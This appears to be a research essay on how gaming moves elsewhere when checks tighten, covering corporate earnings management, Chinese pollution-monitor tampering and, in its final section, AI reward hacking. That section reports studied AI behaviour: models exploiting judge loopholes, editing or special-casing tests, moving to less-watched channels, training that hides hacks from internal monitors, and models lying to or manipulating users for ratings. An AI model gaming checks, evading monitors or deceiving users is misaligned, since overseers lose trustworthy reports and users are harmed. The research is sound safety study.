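Cohen and colleagues' data are also some evidence that the reward matters more than the monitor. Stock options grew to as much as 45% of top executives' pay in 2001. Once the researchers accounted for the structure of pay, abnormal accruals were no longer unusually high in the scandal years. This doesn't prove that options caused the manipulation, since the boom could have encouraged both. Still, manipulation seems to have changed along with the reward well before Congress tightened the checks.

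Pay does not fully explain the fall in abnormal accruals, because they were still lower after 2002 with the same controls in place, so either the Act or the scandals also had an effect. The evidence that firms replaced some of this manipulation by changing how they ran the business comes more from clawbacks and comment letters than from the Act. Firms that faced these new checks on their accounts changed differently from similar firms that did not. The clearest evidence is that managers under heavy pressure cut discretionary spending. The evidence for overproduction is weaker, because production costs rose after the Act but not after clawbacks. No study has measured both kinds of manipulation on a common scale, so it is unclear whether firms replaced most of the lost accrual manipulation or only a small part of it.

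## What the real distortions cost, and who noticed

Cancelling a research project might cost a firm millions or nothing, and biasing an estimate might mislead investors for years or only for months. To compare the harm, *Information versus Investment* (Terry, Whited and Zakolyukina, 2022) estimates a model in which the same manager can do both.

### The manager's two choices

Each year, the manager decides how much to spend on intangible investment, such as research, and how far to misstate the firm's book value. The firm then reports

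*earnings = operating profit − intangible investment + accounting noise + change in the misstatement*

Accounting rules treat intangible investment as an immediate expense. Cutting $1 million of it therefore adds $1 million to this year's earnings, but leaves the firm with fewer new products to sell next year. A misstatement doesn't reduce the number of new products, but it has to keep growing to keep raising earnings. If a manager overstates book value by $5 million, earnings rise by $5 million this year. Keeping the overstatement at $5 million adds nothing to next year's earnings, and removing it lowers them by $5 million. To get the same boost again, the manager has to increase the overstatement to $10 million.

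The manager owns shares, which reward good investment, but also earns a bonus for reaching average earnings and loses a little when earnings are far from the average. Any misstatement has a fixed chance of discovery each year. If it is discovered, the firm corrects its accounts and the manager suffers a penalty that grows with the size of the misstatement. Under these incentives, managers often cut investment when accounting noise lowers earnings and raise it when noise increases them. An owner who cared only about the firm's value would ignore the noise, because it is unrelated to what an investment will earn.

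Terry and colleagues used the accounts of 5,918 American listed firms from 1999 to 2015, and the corrections that 646 of them later made for revenue errors or for irregularities such as suspected fraud. Using the years after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, they set ten parameters so that simulated firms matched real ones on 21 statistics, such as how much investment varies and how often firms correct their accounts. The match is good in most respects, but the average misstatement among firms that get caught is 22% of sales in the simulation and 9% in the data. Real firms' intangible investment was about 2.5% lower in the years they misreported, which suggests that managers misreport and cut investment at the same time. The simulation reproduces this pattern, although the researchers did not build it in.

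### An economy without false reports

The researchers then made the penalty so severe that nobody in the model would misreport. In a separate experiment, they removed the manager's short-term pay incentives instead.

| Experiment | Cost of capital | Average firm value | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 8.22% | Baseline | Baseline |
| No false reporting | 8.56% | −5.7% | +0.1% |
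| No short-term pay incentives | 8.08% | +2.4% | −0.02% |

When managers can't misreport, they distort investment more. Their reports are accurate, but investors learn less from them about the firm's long-run value, because high earnings may now come from cancelling a project.

Less informative earnings raise the cost of capital, the return a firm has to offer to attract money. Households in the model see only reported earnings, while the financial intermediary that trades shares with them knows each firm's true condition. If a share is worth $100, a household overpays when earnings make it look worth $110 and sells for too little when they make it look worth $90. Households lose more on these trades when earnings are less informative, so they demand a higher return to invest.

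By a rough calculation, a firm that will pay out $10 million next year, with payouts growing by 2% a year, is worth about $161 million at the first cost of capital in the table and $152 million at the second. That is a drop of about 5%, so most of the 5.7% loss seems to come from more expensive capital rather than from the direct waste of badly timed investment.

Economic growth hardly changes, and welfare rises slightly even though firms lose value. Managers who can't misreport invest more on average, because a larger base of profits gives them more to adjust. Other firms can build on the resulting innovations, a benefit the investing firm's shareholders don't receive.

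### Why harsher penalties could still help

The 5.7% loss comes from eliminating false reports entirely. A moderate increase from today's penalties mainly reduces lying, which makes earnings more informative and capital cheaper. Further increases lead managers to distort investment so much that earnings become less informative again. In the model, firm value is highest when the part of the penalty that grows with the misstatement is about 2.3 times its estimated level, and welfare is highest at about 2.6 times, so today's penalties may be too weak.

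*Information versus Investment* (2022), a research brief from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, suggests that "a little bit of lying" about short-run performance might be a good thing. In the model, that is true only compared with no lying at all. At the estimated penalties, there is already more lying than is good for shareholders.

The 5.7% is not an estimate of the Act's cost either. Terry and colleagues estimate that the yearly chance of discovery was 1.6% before the Act and 1.3% after it, while the penalty rose slightly. The pre-Act estimates are very imprecise, but nothing in the results suggests that the Act brought firms close to a complete ban.

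Removing the short-term incentives ends both kinds of gaming and raises firm value, as people who blame the reward would expect. But the estimated gain ranges from 0.3%, if only research counts as investment, to 13.9%, if the model is fitted to the more serious corrections alone. The estimated loss from banning false reports varies less, from 4.4% to 8.3%. Terry and colleagues also doubt that firms could remove these incentives in practice, because conflicts between owners and managers create them.

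The model probably understates the harm of false reporting compared with real distortion. It leaves out lawsuits and lost customers because the researchers did not want the cost of punishment to drive the results. It also leaves out economy-wide risk. Households in the model require a return of about 5.1%, while firms pay 8.2%, and without that risk the whole gap is due to households' lack of information. Economists usually attribute much of such a gap to risk. The results changed little when the researchers varied the return firms pay between 7.5% and 9%, but even at 7.5% the model attributes a large gap to lack of information.

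A ban on misreporting could also lower firm value even if managers do not switch to real distortions. *Consequences of Misreporting* (Celentano, Choi and Coyle, 2026) models this case, with managers who inflate profits to raise money more cheaply. In the model, a ban lowers shareholder value by 3.1% and the average investment rate by 7.5%, because investors now set their terms according to true profits. The firms had previously gained at the expense of the investors they deceived, so a fall in firm value after a crackdown may partly reflect the loss of that gain, which is hard to count as harm.

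### Share prices and patents

Mason and Morton (2020) provide more direct evidence in *The Economic Effects of Earnings Management Pre- and Post-SOX*. They found that the increase in real earnings management after the Act lowered the average firm's value, and that investors seemed slow to recognize this and adjust share prices. Over the same period, investors almost entirely stopped mispricing abnormal accruals, even though the quality of those accruals had not improved. Like the other comparisons of the years before and after 2002, theirs can't fully separate the Act's effects from those of other changes.

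A 2018 paper by Bereskin, Hsu and Rotenberg compared research cuts that appeared to be related to earnings management with other research cuts. The first group led to fewer and less influential patents than the second, and less innovation for the money spent. Since every firm in the comparison was cutting research, a smaller budget alone doesn't explain the difference. Managers trying to hit a target may cut whatever is quickest to stop, including their best projects.

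Lamoreaux, Myers and Snow (2024) connect this damage to monitoring in *Costs of Public Auditor Oversight*. The Act created a board to inspect auditors, but the board could inspect abroad only after foreign governments allowed it, which they did at different times. After inspections began, companies used more real earnings management, especially if they had less room to manipulate accruals. Inspections were also associated with less innovation, particularly in companies that made larger discretionary cuts to research. The staggered start makes this better evidence than a comparison of companies before and after 2002, although governments may have admitted inspectors for reasons that also affected business.

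A British reform in 2005 worked in the opposite direction. Until then, firms could treat development spending as an immediate expense. New international standards required them to record qualifying projects as assets and spread the expense over later years. *R&D Accounting, Earnings Management, and Investment Efficiency* (Oswald, Ryu and Zarowin, 2023) compared 134 firms that had to switch with 141 that continued to expense everything.

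Before the reform, both groups cut research spending to meet earnings targets. Afterwards, the firms that switched stopped making these cuts and instead recorded a larger share of their spending as assets. Their investment became more efficient than the other group's, mainly among firms that had reduced these cuts. Giving managers more room to adjust the accounts seems to have made them distort the business less, as the displacement view predicts.

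But the reform also reduced how much a real cut raises current profit. If a firm spreads development costs over five years, cutting $1 million adds only about $200,000 to this year's profit, instead of the full $1 million under the old rules. Managers may have stopped cutting research because it no longer helped much, whether or not they had another way to reach the target. The two groups also did different work. Healthcare firms, for example, often kept expensing their spending because they could not be sure a project would pay off.

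### Firms that did well afterwards

Not all the evidence points to damage. *The Relation Between Earnings Management Using Real Activities Manipulation and Future Performance* (Gunny, 2010) examined firms that had apparently used real actions to just avoid a loss or just match the previous year's profit. These firms later performed better than firms that missed or just met the same targets without using real actions.

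Gunny suggests that meeting the target may bring benefits that help the firm later, or that managers use it to signal confidence in the future. A manager who expects a strong year ahead can give up some of that year's profit to meet the target now. In that case, the firm's later success does not show that the cuts helped, since it might have done even better without them. But it does show that a firm caught making such cuts is not necessarily in decline.

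Pressure to hit a target can improve research. *Innovation under Pressure* (Almeida, Fos and colleagues, 2024) studied firms that had an incentive to buy back their own shares to meet an earnings-per-share target. For example, a firm that earns $99 million and has 100 million shares is one cent short of a target of $1 per share, but it can close the gap by buying back a million shares. Firms under this pressure later produced more valuable and more frequently cited patents. The gains were concentrated in firms that were already efficient at innovation and that reorganized their research without cutting it.

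These results are compatible with the evidence on patents. Bereskin and colleagues studied firms that cut research, whereas the gains in Almeida and colleagues' study came from firms that kept spending and chose their projects better. Gunny measured firms' later performance, which may hold up for some time after a firm gives up a promising invention. The harm from a real action depends heavily on what the manager cuts, so an average for all real earnings management is a poor guide to any particular case.

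### Hidden actions and ambiguous ones

Summaries of this research, such as Kellogg Insight's *Beneficial or Detrimental Legislation*, describe real earnings management as harder to detect than accrual manipulation. "Harder to detect" could mean that outsiders can't see what the company did, or that they see it but can't tell it from an ordinary business decision.

False accounts may be harder to detect than real distortions, if detection means seeing the action. Celentano and colleagues estimate that a misreporting firm has a 2.1% chance of being caught in each period, so a firm that never stopped would go undetected for 48 years on average. Terry and colleagues' estimate is even lower. Both estimates depend on the models and on the corrections that firms eventually publish, but they suggest that false accounting usually stays hidden. When an auditor finds an invoice for a sale that never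 took place, however, there is little doubt that the firm misreported.

Real distortions are often visible in a firm's accounts, which may show that research spending fell, unsold stock piled up or cash ran down, but not why. Roychowdhury's definition of real manipulation depends on the manager's motive, and two firms with different motives can publish identical figures.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 firms cut research spending to hit a target, and another 300 cut it because a project failed or a cheaper method became available. An auditor who objected to all 400 cuts would be wrong three times out of four. Checking the amounts more carefully would not help, because the amounts are correct. The auditor would be right more often by objecting only when a firm barely met its target, but Gunny's evidence suggests that many of those firms would go on to do well.

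This ambiguity is the main problem for auditors, because an accurately reported cut passes an audit even if the decision was foolish. Investors can object to bad decisions, but they also struggle to recognize them. Mason and Morton used public data, so investors had access to the information about operating decisions that they were slow to price.

Researchers can sometimes tell accrual manipulation from real manipulation in hindsight. Both borrow earnings from later periods, but accrual manipulation lowers later accruals, while real manipulation mainly lowers later cash flow. Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek (2025), in *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management*, used this difference to study firms whose annual profits rose slightly without any growth in sales. A mix of 35% real and 65% accrual manipulation best explained those firms' later results. Among firms that just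 met a quarterly forecast, they found only accrual manipulation, perhaps because managers can do little to change a business in the last weeks of a quarter. The method needs a group of firms and another year of results, so an auditor can't use it to judge whether a particular cut is suspect.

Gerakos and colleagues also describe a broader objection from the accounting scholar Ball, who doubts that academics with public data can find widespread manipulation that well-informed auditors miss. This objection is strong against many estimates of accrual manipulation but weaker for real manipulation, since an auditor may notice a cut in research spending and suspect the reason but have no grounds to reject the accounts.

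Large shareholders are freer to question a business decision, but not all of them want to. A 1998 study by Bushee, which Oswald and colleagues cite, found that high institutional ownership made companies less likely to cut research for the sake of earnings, unless the institutions were short-term owners.

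## What happened when China's pollution monitors became hard to falsify

An auditor who suspects that a manager cut research to hit a target has no independent record of what an honest manager would have done. Air pollution reports are easier to check because satellites can observe the haze over a city. Between 2012 and 2014, China connected its air-quality stations directly to the central government, which made false reports much harder to send. Researchers could then estimate how much officials had falsified the data before the change and look for what they did instead afterward.

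Chinese officials faced pressure much like that on executives with earnings targets, since their promotion depended partly on meeting central targets. Before automation, each city's environmental bureau collected its own readings and submitted them without outside checks, so it could leave out the most polluted hours or write down a lower number. After automation, stations sent their readings to the central government and the public in real time, and the system raised an alert when readings from neighboring stations didn't match.

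### The jump on the day of automation

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, examined reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometers across, at 654 stations in 123 cities around the day each city automated its stations. They used a regression discontinuity, which fits one trend to the readings before that day and another to the readings after it, then measures the gap between the two trends on the day itself. Actual pollution should not change suddenly that day, and the cities kept the same PM10 instruments, so a sudden gap shows how much pollution the old reports had left out.

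Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic meter, which is 35% of the average after automation. Neither satellite measurements of haze nor the weather showed a similar jump. Cities could automate before their deadline, so some might have picked a date when falling seasonal pollution would hide the change. But in the 84 cities that waited for the deadline, the jump was larger, at 57 micrograms.

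Officials seem to have falsified mainly PM10 readings. PM10 determined the official pollution index more than 90% of the time, so they had less reason to falsify readings of other pollutants. When monitoring was automated, reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and reported sulfur dioxide did not clearly change. Among the 74 cities with the most complete data, 33 had a statistically significant jump in reported PM10, and the jumps tended to be larger in poorer and more polluted cities.

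Greenstone and colleagues also estimated the falsification by training a neural network to predict PM10 from satellite and weather data after automation, then applying it to the earlier period. The predicted average was 29% above the reported one. Both methods probably miss some tampering. If someone sprayed water at a station both before and after automation, the readings would be too low in both periods, and the jump in readings at automation would not include the effect of the spraying.

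### Cleaner air near the monitors

The central government judges a city by the average reading across its stations, so officials who can no longer falsify the readings can still improve them by cleaning the air only around the stations. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that many officials did this.

They used satellite estimates of PM2.5, the finer particles up to 2.5 micrometers across, for the whole country from 2008 to 2017. Before automation, pollution near the monitors and in unmonitored areas had followed similar trends. Afterwards, pollution within 3 km of a monitor fell by 3.2% relative to unmonitored areas, and the effect weakened steadily with distance.

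A policy bulletin on the study, *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (2025), describes how officials did this. Heat-detecting satellites showed that the probability of industrial activity within 3 km of a monitor fell by 10.1%, again relative to unmonitored areas. Humidity rose near the monitors, as it would if officials were spraying water. The study also found 121 government documents from 72 cities that openly called for measures near monitors, such as restrictions on coal, dust and traffic. Spraying beside a sensor counts as tampering, so part of the 3.2% may reflect tampering rather than world distortion.

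Automation had a small and statistically insignificant effect on pollution across whole cities. This could mean that officials moved pollution away from the monitors without reducing it, or that pollution fell near the monitors and stayed the same elsewhere. If the areas within 3 km of a monitor made up a tenth of a city, for example, a 3.2% drop in those areas alone would lower the city's average by only about 0.3%, which would be hard to detect.

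The most direct sign of displacement is that the gap between monitored and unmonitored areas grew more in cities that had manipulated their data. These cities had relied most on falsification, so when automation made it hard, they had the most reason to find another way to lower their readings. But cities that falsified more were also more polluted, and China began a national campaign against pollution at about the same time as automation. These cities might therefore have cleaned up around their monitors even if they had never falsified anything.

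The gap was also larger in cities with pollution targets, in cities whose leaders had better prospects of promotion, and in provinces where the public was less involved in environmental issues.

### How much of the tampering did local cleaning replace?

The 35% figure is a jump in the PM10 that stations reported, while the 3.2% figure is a difference in PM2.5 between two kinds of area, estimated from satellites. Because the figures measure different things, dividing 3.2% by 35% doesn't show how much of the tampering was replaced by local cleaning. Satellite estimates also average over an area, so they could miss cleaning in the few streets closest to a station.

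The station readings are rougher but more useful evidence. If officials had fully replaced false reports with local cleaning, reported pollution would have returned to its old level. Greenstone and colleagues tracked stations for a year after automation and found that reported PM10 stayed about 24% to 32% higher than it would have been without automation. In that first year, local cleaning replaced only part of the reduction in reported pollution that officials had achieved by falsifying data, though they may have needed more time to clean up.

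Polluters can also exploit timing. *Pollution in the Rain* (Zhao and Yuan, 2026) found that Chinese firms release untreated wastewater during heavy rain. The rain dilutes the wastewater, and the regulations are designed mainly for dry weather.

### Mist cannons

Automation protected the data once it left the instrument, but officials could still interfere with the air going in. Many used mist cannons, which are usually mounted on trucks and spray fine droplets to bring down dust. Officials in the city of Xinyu used them around a monitoring station in September and October 2017, according to *Cities used cannons to improve air quality data* (Zheng, 2018). In late November, Shaoyang sent two trucks to spray near two stations during smog, according to Caixin (2018).

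*Frozen water offers evidence of deception* (Zheng, 2018) describes how the city of Shizuishan used a mist cannon for several days in December to clear the air around a monitoring station on the roof of the local environmental bureau. The water froze on the building's walls and revealed what the city had done.

The environment ministry punished officials for spraying nine stations in seven cities that December and January. Some lost their posts or were demoted, and others received warnings (Hou, 2018, *Air quality data faked; officials punished*). In one case, seven people entered a station in Changde and two of them sprayed the equipment directly.

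These cases cluster around the end of 2017, when the national pollution targets were due. The deadline could explain the timing, but so could winter smog or a burst of inspections. It is also unclear how much the spraying changed the readings. Engineers estimate that mist cannons can reduce PM10 by 20% and PM2.5 by 5%, according to Sixth Tone. When the ministry announced the first cases, it did not say how much the readings had changed, as Caixin's *Officials Blasted for Literally Watering Down Bad Air Data* (2018) noted.

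### Paying the firm that runs the monitor

By then, the central government had tried to keep cities away from the stations. In 2016 it transferred the operation of nearly 1,500 stations from local governments to six private firms, which it paid itself. Each firm won two contracts covering cities in several provinces, which made it harder for the firm to build close ties with any one city.

But cities could still hire the same firms for other work, such as running local monitoring stations outside the national network. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, examined 431 such contracts from 2015 to 2018. They compared each city's dealings with the firm assigned to its national stations and with the other five firms. After the reform, the assigned firm's chance of winning a contract in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the others, from a base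 of 12.5%. The increase came mainly from cities whose Communist Party secretary was still young enough to be promoted.

Once a city had signed a contract with its assigned firm, its stations reported 3.3% to 5% less pollution. Satellite estimates of PM2.5 within 10 km of the stations did not change. Fisman and colleagues conclude that the firms were helping cities lower the readings in return for business.

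They chose satellite data carefully, because some pollution maps depend on the stations' readings. The maps in *Spatiotemporal continuous estimates of daily 1-km PM2.5 from 2000 to present* (Xiao, Geng and colleagues, 2022), for example, come from a model trained on ground readings, so falsified readings could distort the maps too.

Lin Yang, who led the study of areas near monitors, doubts that the satellite comparison proves tampering. In a discussion of *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, Yang (2026) points out that a city might move a factory from 2 km away to 7 km away. The air near the station would really be cleaner, and the station would record it accurately, but the average within 10 km would stay the same. Fisman and colleagues also examined haze within 5 km, but that area is still almost three times as large as the area within 3 km.

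Other evidence does point to tampering. Rain normally lowers particle readings, but it lowered them less after a city hired its assigned firm, as if someone had already been spraying water. Yang also describes a 2018 case in the city of Linfen, where people blocked air inlets, sprayed sensors and pointed electric fans at the sampling ports, reducing readings by 30% to 50%. Police detained 16 people, including environmental officials and staff of the private operator, one of the six firms. A former director of the environmental bureau went to prison for two years.

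Fisman and colleagues also argue that captured monitors let officials go easier on large polluters nearby. After a city hired its assigned firm, the chance that a factory within 15 km of a station received an air-pollution penalty in a given quarter fell by 2.2 percentage points relative to factories 30 to 45 km away. Most of this difference comes from stricter enforcement far from the stations, where factories tend to be smaller. The chance of a penalty rose by 1.8 points for the distant factories and fell by only about 0.4 points for the nearby ones.

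Fisman and colleagues estimate that collusion undid 65% to 130% of the reform's improvement in air quality in the cities involved. This estimate is weak. Among cities with high initial pollution, those that hired their assigned firm improved by 0.56 micrograms less than the others. Fisman and colleagues divide this by 0.42 to 0.86 micrograms, which is an earlier study's estimate of the effect of installing real-time monitors, not of handing them to private firms.

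Cities may have hired their assigned firms partly for convenience. Even if the firms did collude, the reform may have helped. Yang notes that a city bureau that ran its own stations could tamper without giving anything up, whereas now it has to award a contract, and the firm has to risk losing its work for the central government. The earlier study, *Informed Enforcement* (Axbard and Deng, 2020), found that station readings tracked satellite data more closely once private firms took over, which suggests less tampering overall.

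In September 2026, China's environment minister said that fraud by monitoring agencies remained serious, according to Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026). An environmental code that took effect in August 2026 explicitly bans interfering with sampling and altering monitoring conditions.

### Was the public better off?

False readings hid the danger from people breathing polluted air. After monitoring was automated, monthly online searches for anti-haze masks tripled and searches for air filters rose by 17% to 20%. Greenstone and colleagues could not tell how much of the increase came from more accurate readings, because the government was also publicizing air pollution more. Still, people could now protect themselves on days when the old reports might have understated the danger.

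Local cleaning further benefited people living near monitors, and the small city-wide effect is no evidence that air quality worsened overall. But monitors are more common in developed urban areas, so richer city residents benefited more than people in the countryside. The monitors also became less representative of their cities, which could lead the central government to reward officials for progress that most residents had not experienced.

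Axbard and Deng found more hopeful results in 177 cities that received their first monitors in 2015. The number of monitors in each city depended on rules about population and area. Each additional monitor increased enforcement by about 20% and reduced satellite-measured pollution across the city by about 3%. Officials punished heavy polluters more severely and stepped up enforcement in dry periods, when pollution was higher. These cities were gaining monitors, whereas many of the cities in Yang and colleagues' study were automating stations they already had. Extra monitors put more of a city under observation, which may explain why the benefits spread further.

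On this evidence, the public was probably better off with accurate readings and some selective cleaning than with false readings. But the pollution targets themselves did hidden harm. Graff Zivin, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Unseen Costs of Blue Skies* that local governments under pressure to reduce PM2.5 neglected the chemicals that form ozone. Ozone rose, which caused more deaths and reduced the number of birds. The researchers conservatively estimate that this damage cut the policy's net benefits by about 24%.

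## Do trained AI systems shift in the same way?

Researchers can repeat an AI system's training with one route to a high score closed and count what the system does instead, whereas they can't rerun a Chinese city's history from 2012 with its old pollution monitors. A system that keeps gaming its score might hide the same hack better, find another way to corrupt the report, or earn a truthful high score by doing something harmful. Only the third response would match what some firms apparently did when they cut research after stricter checks on their accounts. The AI experiments have mostly found the first two, partly because few of them gave the system any way to affect the world.

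### Closing one loophole

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on math problems. A second language model, the judge, compared each answer with the correct one and decided whether it earned reward. Some judges of this kind accept a lone curly bracket, or just the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer.

The model rarely wrote such things on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses fitted any of the 14 patterns the researchers tracked. They therefore fine-tuned the model on examples containing the patterns, then trained it against the judge for 300 steps, with 256 responses per step. Before this training began, they calculated how many rewarded responses each pattern should produce per step:

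*exposure = 256 × share of responses with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts*

For example, if the model writes "Thought process:" in 4% of its responses and the judge accepts 60% of them, the pattern earns reward about six times per step. A pattern that appears in 1% of responses earns reward only about twice per step, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time. In all 12 of the main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure.

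The researchers then repeated four runs with one pattern blocked. In two of them, they blocked the pattern the judge accepted most often, which was not the one the model had exploited first. The model still exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two, they blocked the pattern the model had exploited first, and it exploited another one instead. The block delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

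Displacement was fast here, but the model moved from one fake answer to another. It could only write text for a judge, so it had no harmful action to move to. The researchers planted the replacement patterns, and in three control runs without planting, the model exploited nothing. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took over within 300 steps. A model can therefore switch quickly to a second loophole if it already tries that loophole often enough, but blocking the first does not guarantee it will find another.

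Similarly, Liu and Xia (2026) found in *Monitoring One Channel Is Not Communication Control* that when a monitor watched one route more closely than another, activity moved to the less-watched route. Watching both routes equally removed most of the shift.

### Taking shortcuts away from working agents

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes tasks that AI agents can complete honestly or by taking a shortcut. For example, an agent that has to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records might notice a file that already lists them. Thaman tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on these tasks, then applied four fixes to the environment, separately and together.

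| Fix | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomized intermediate files | 5.2% |
| A check on every step | 4.4% |
| Access to fewer files | 4.1% |
| A stricter grader that the agent cannot reach | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

These figures count every kind of exploit that Thaman tracked. Each fix alone lowered the total from 6.5% by 20% to 42%, so agents that lost one shortcut did not always switch to another. The agents also completed 82.8% of tasks with all four fixes and 83.2% with none, so most of them probably did not need the shortcuts.

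The benchmark could still have missed some displacement. Thaman did not count the types of exploit that remained after each fix. Nobody trained the models in the repaired environments, so an agent had only one attempt at a task to find another exploit. All the exploits targeted the evaluation, and the agents could not have harmed anyone outside it because they had no network access.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents tests that contradicted the written instructions and told the agents to follow the instructions, so an agent could pass the tests only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5, one of the best models at the time, cheated on 54% of the tasks in one set and 76% in another.

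Some agents edited the tests, while others left them alone and wrote code that recognized a particular test and returned the expected answer. Editing a test is tampering, because it corrupts the report. Writing code for a particular test is closer to world distortion, because the code does pass the unaltered test but is now wrong for anyone who uses it. Making the tests read-only should therefore prevent the editing but not the test-specific code.

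Read-only access stopped agents from editing tests, and it worked particularly well on Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mostly that way. If this model had simply switched to writing code for particular tests, its cheating rate would hardly have changed. Other forms of cheating continued, but the comparison combines all forms of cheating, so it doesn't show whether any of the others increased. Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost zero, but it also made the agents worse at ordinary tasks.

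### What an agent can find if it tries

The agents in both benchmarks were supposed to do the task properly. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) instead told agents to cheat, which shows how many ways to cheat remain when an agent is looking for them. They first moved the grading program into a separate environment and copied across only the files that the task was supposed to produce, so the agent could no longer edit the grader. Next, one AI model repeatedly searched for exploits while another repaired the grader, with checks to ensure that honest solutions still passed.

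The table shows how often Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than the one that made the repairs, cheated successfully on 102 command-line tasks.

| Help given to the agent | Original tasks | Grader isolated | After repeated repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Examples of publicly known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| The grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Isolating the grader made most known exploits useless. Without help, the agent found a working exploit in fewer than a third of its attempts. But when it could read the grader's code, isolation made almost no difference. Other exploits already existed, and the agent had mainly lacked the information to find them.

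This suggests that displacement depends heavily on how hard it is to find exploits. The repairs reduced cheating even by an agent that could read the code, and honest agents still solved about 91% of the tasks. But fixing one hole often leaves others. Zeng and colleagues describe one task that agents could pass with a fake software package, process or program. In a separate audit of 1,860 tasks, they found exploits in 22%.

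Developers see something similar during large training runs. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a run in which developers audited the training environments beforehand, then made 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during training. Some of these fixes repaired broken tasks rather than blocking hacks, so the total doesn't show how often the model moved from a blocked hack to a new one.

In all this work, the agents mostly switched from one way of getting false credit to another. An agent confined to a test environment might fool its grader with a fake program, but it has no customers to mistreat or research budget to cut.

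### Hiding the same hack

A monitor can also fail because training makes the same kind of hack harder to detect. Models penalized by simple monitors still learned to hack in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), but other experiments have had better results.

*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) compares two ways of using monitors that read a model's internal activity. When the monitor's output changed the model's reward, hacking stayed low in all three training runs. When training penalized the internal activity directly, one version kept hacking low in two runs but not in the third.

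The researchers then ran 553 responses they had already labeled through each trained model and checked which ones its monitor flagged. After training with the changed reward, the monitors still caught nearly all the hacking. After training with the direct penalty, they flagged nothing, even in runs where the model had hacked very little. Training had apparently removed the signal that the monitor relied on, so anyone who looked only at the flags would have thought that all of these runs were clean.

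Hacking stayed low in most of the runs, which counts against the idea that pressure from a monitor always leads to a different kind of gaming. The results also show why a fall in detected hacks is poor evidence that a system has switched to another kind of gaming or stopped gaming.

### Training a model to please its users

Systems that talk to people can harm them through conversation alone. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users described a temptation such as taking drugs and gave better ratings if the model encouraged them. In another, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed with an error they could not see. Other users were unsure whether to try something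 harmful. Those who tried it had a good experience, which led them to give better ratings later.

The model behaved well in almost all of these conversations at first. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging drug use, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, and leaving out the risks of harmful choices.

Lying about a booking is tampering, because the user's rating is based on a false belief. Persuading users to do something harmful that they will enjoy is world distortion. Their later rating accurately reflects how they feel, but the model raised it by changing what they did. The researchers describe this setting as unrealistic, since the simulated users always had a good experience. Still, it shows that a model can learn to influence people in harmful ways even when no other way of getting a high rating has been blocked.

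The harm can also be hard to find. In one version of the experiment, only 2% of users would reward bad advice. The model learned to recognize them from hints about their personalities, and behaved normally with everyone else. An inspector who read 50 random conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing none with these users.

Williams and colleagues then tried two safeguards, which helped in some settings and backfired in others. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

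Subtler manipulation is mostly the same hack in a form that is harder to detect, because the model was still seeking approval from the same users. The booking setting could provide a better test of displacement. Besides lying, the model learned to talk users out of their trips, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. A filter that removed only the lies might make this discouragement more common. The user would then miss a trip they wanted, even if the model told them nothing false. An experiment could filter out the lies and compare how often the model discouraged users before and after.

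Developers have seen similar pressures with real users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot whose developers built models to predict whether a user would continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up. The predictions broadly agreed with the developers' usual measure of quality, but they decided not to use them directly as a training reward. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the clarifying question before it, so the predictions favored long answers over useful questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. After one experiment failed, the developers used the predictions only to help rank possible responses.

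A 2025 method by Han and colleagues rewarded a model for responses that real users were likely to react to positively. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that the method improved results with live users but also created pressure towards reward hacking. This suggests that the simulated experiments describe a real problem, but it does not show whether blocking one way of winning approval led the model to use another.

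### Following the rules and defeating their purpose

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* gave a model more room to distort the world by placing it in a simulated society with 72 settings. Of these, 32 were based on real regulations with loopholes that regulators, courts or companies had later tried to close. The researchers removed those corrections. The model wrote a plan, and a separate AI system worked out what it would achieve and scored it.

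One setting rewarded a traveler for reaching a destination cheaply. The model suggested buying a ticket to a city farther away and getting off at the connection, with only hand luggage. This plan would score well without anyone falsifying a fare, because the ticket really would be cheaper, but it would defeat the purpose of the airline's pricing rules. Across the historical settings, the model rediscovered about 61% of the loopholes that people had later tried to close.

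The model could not see or edit the program that calculated its score, so it had to raise the score through simulated actions. The experiment shows that reward training can teach a system to distort the world. Because tampering was never possible, the experiment could not test whether making it harder would push a system to distort the world instead.

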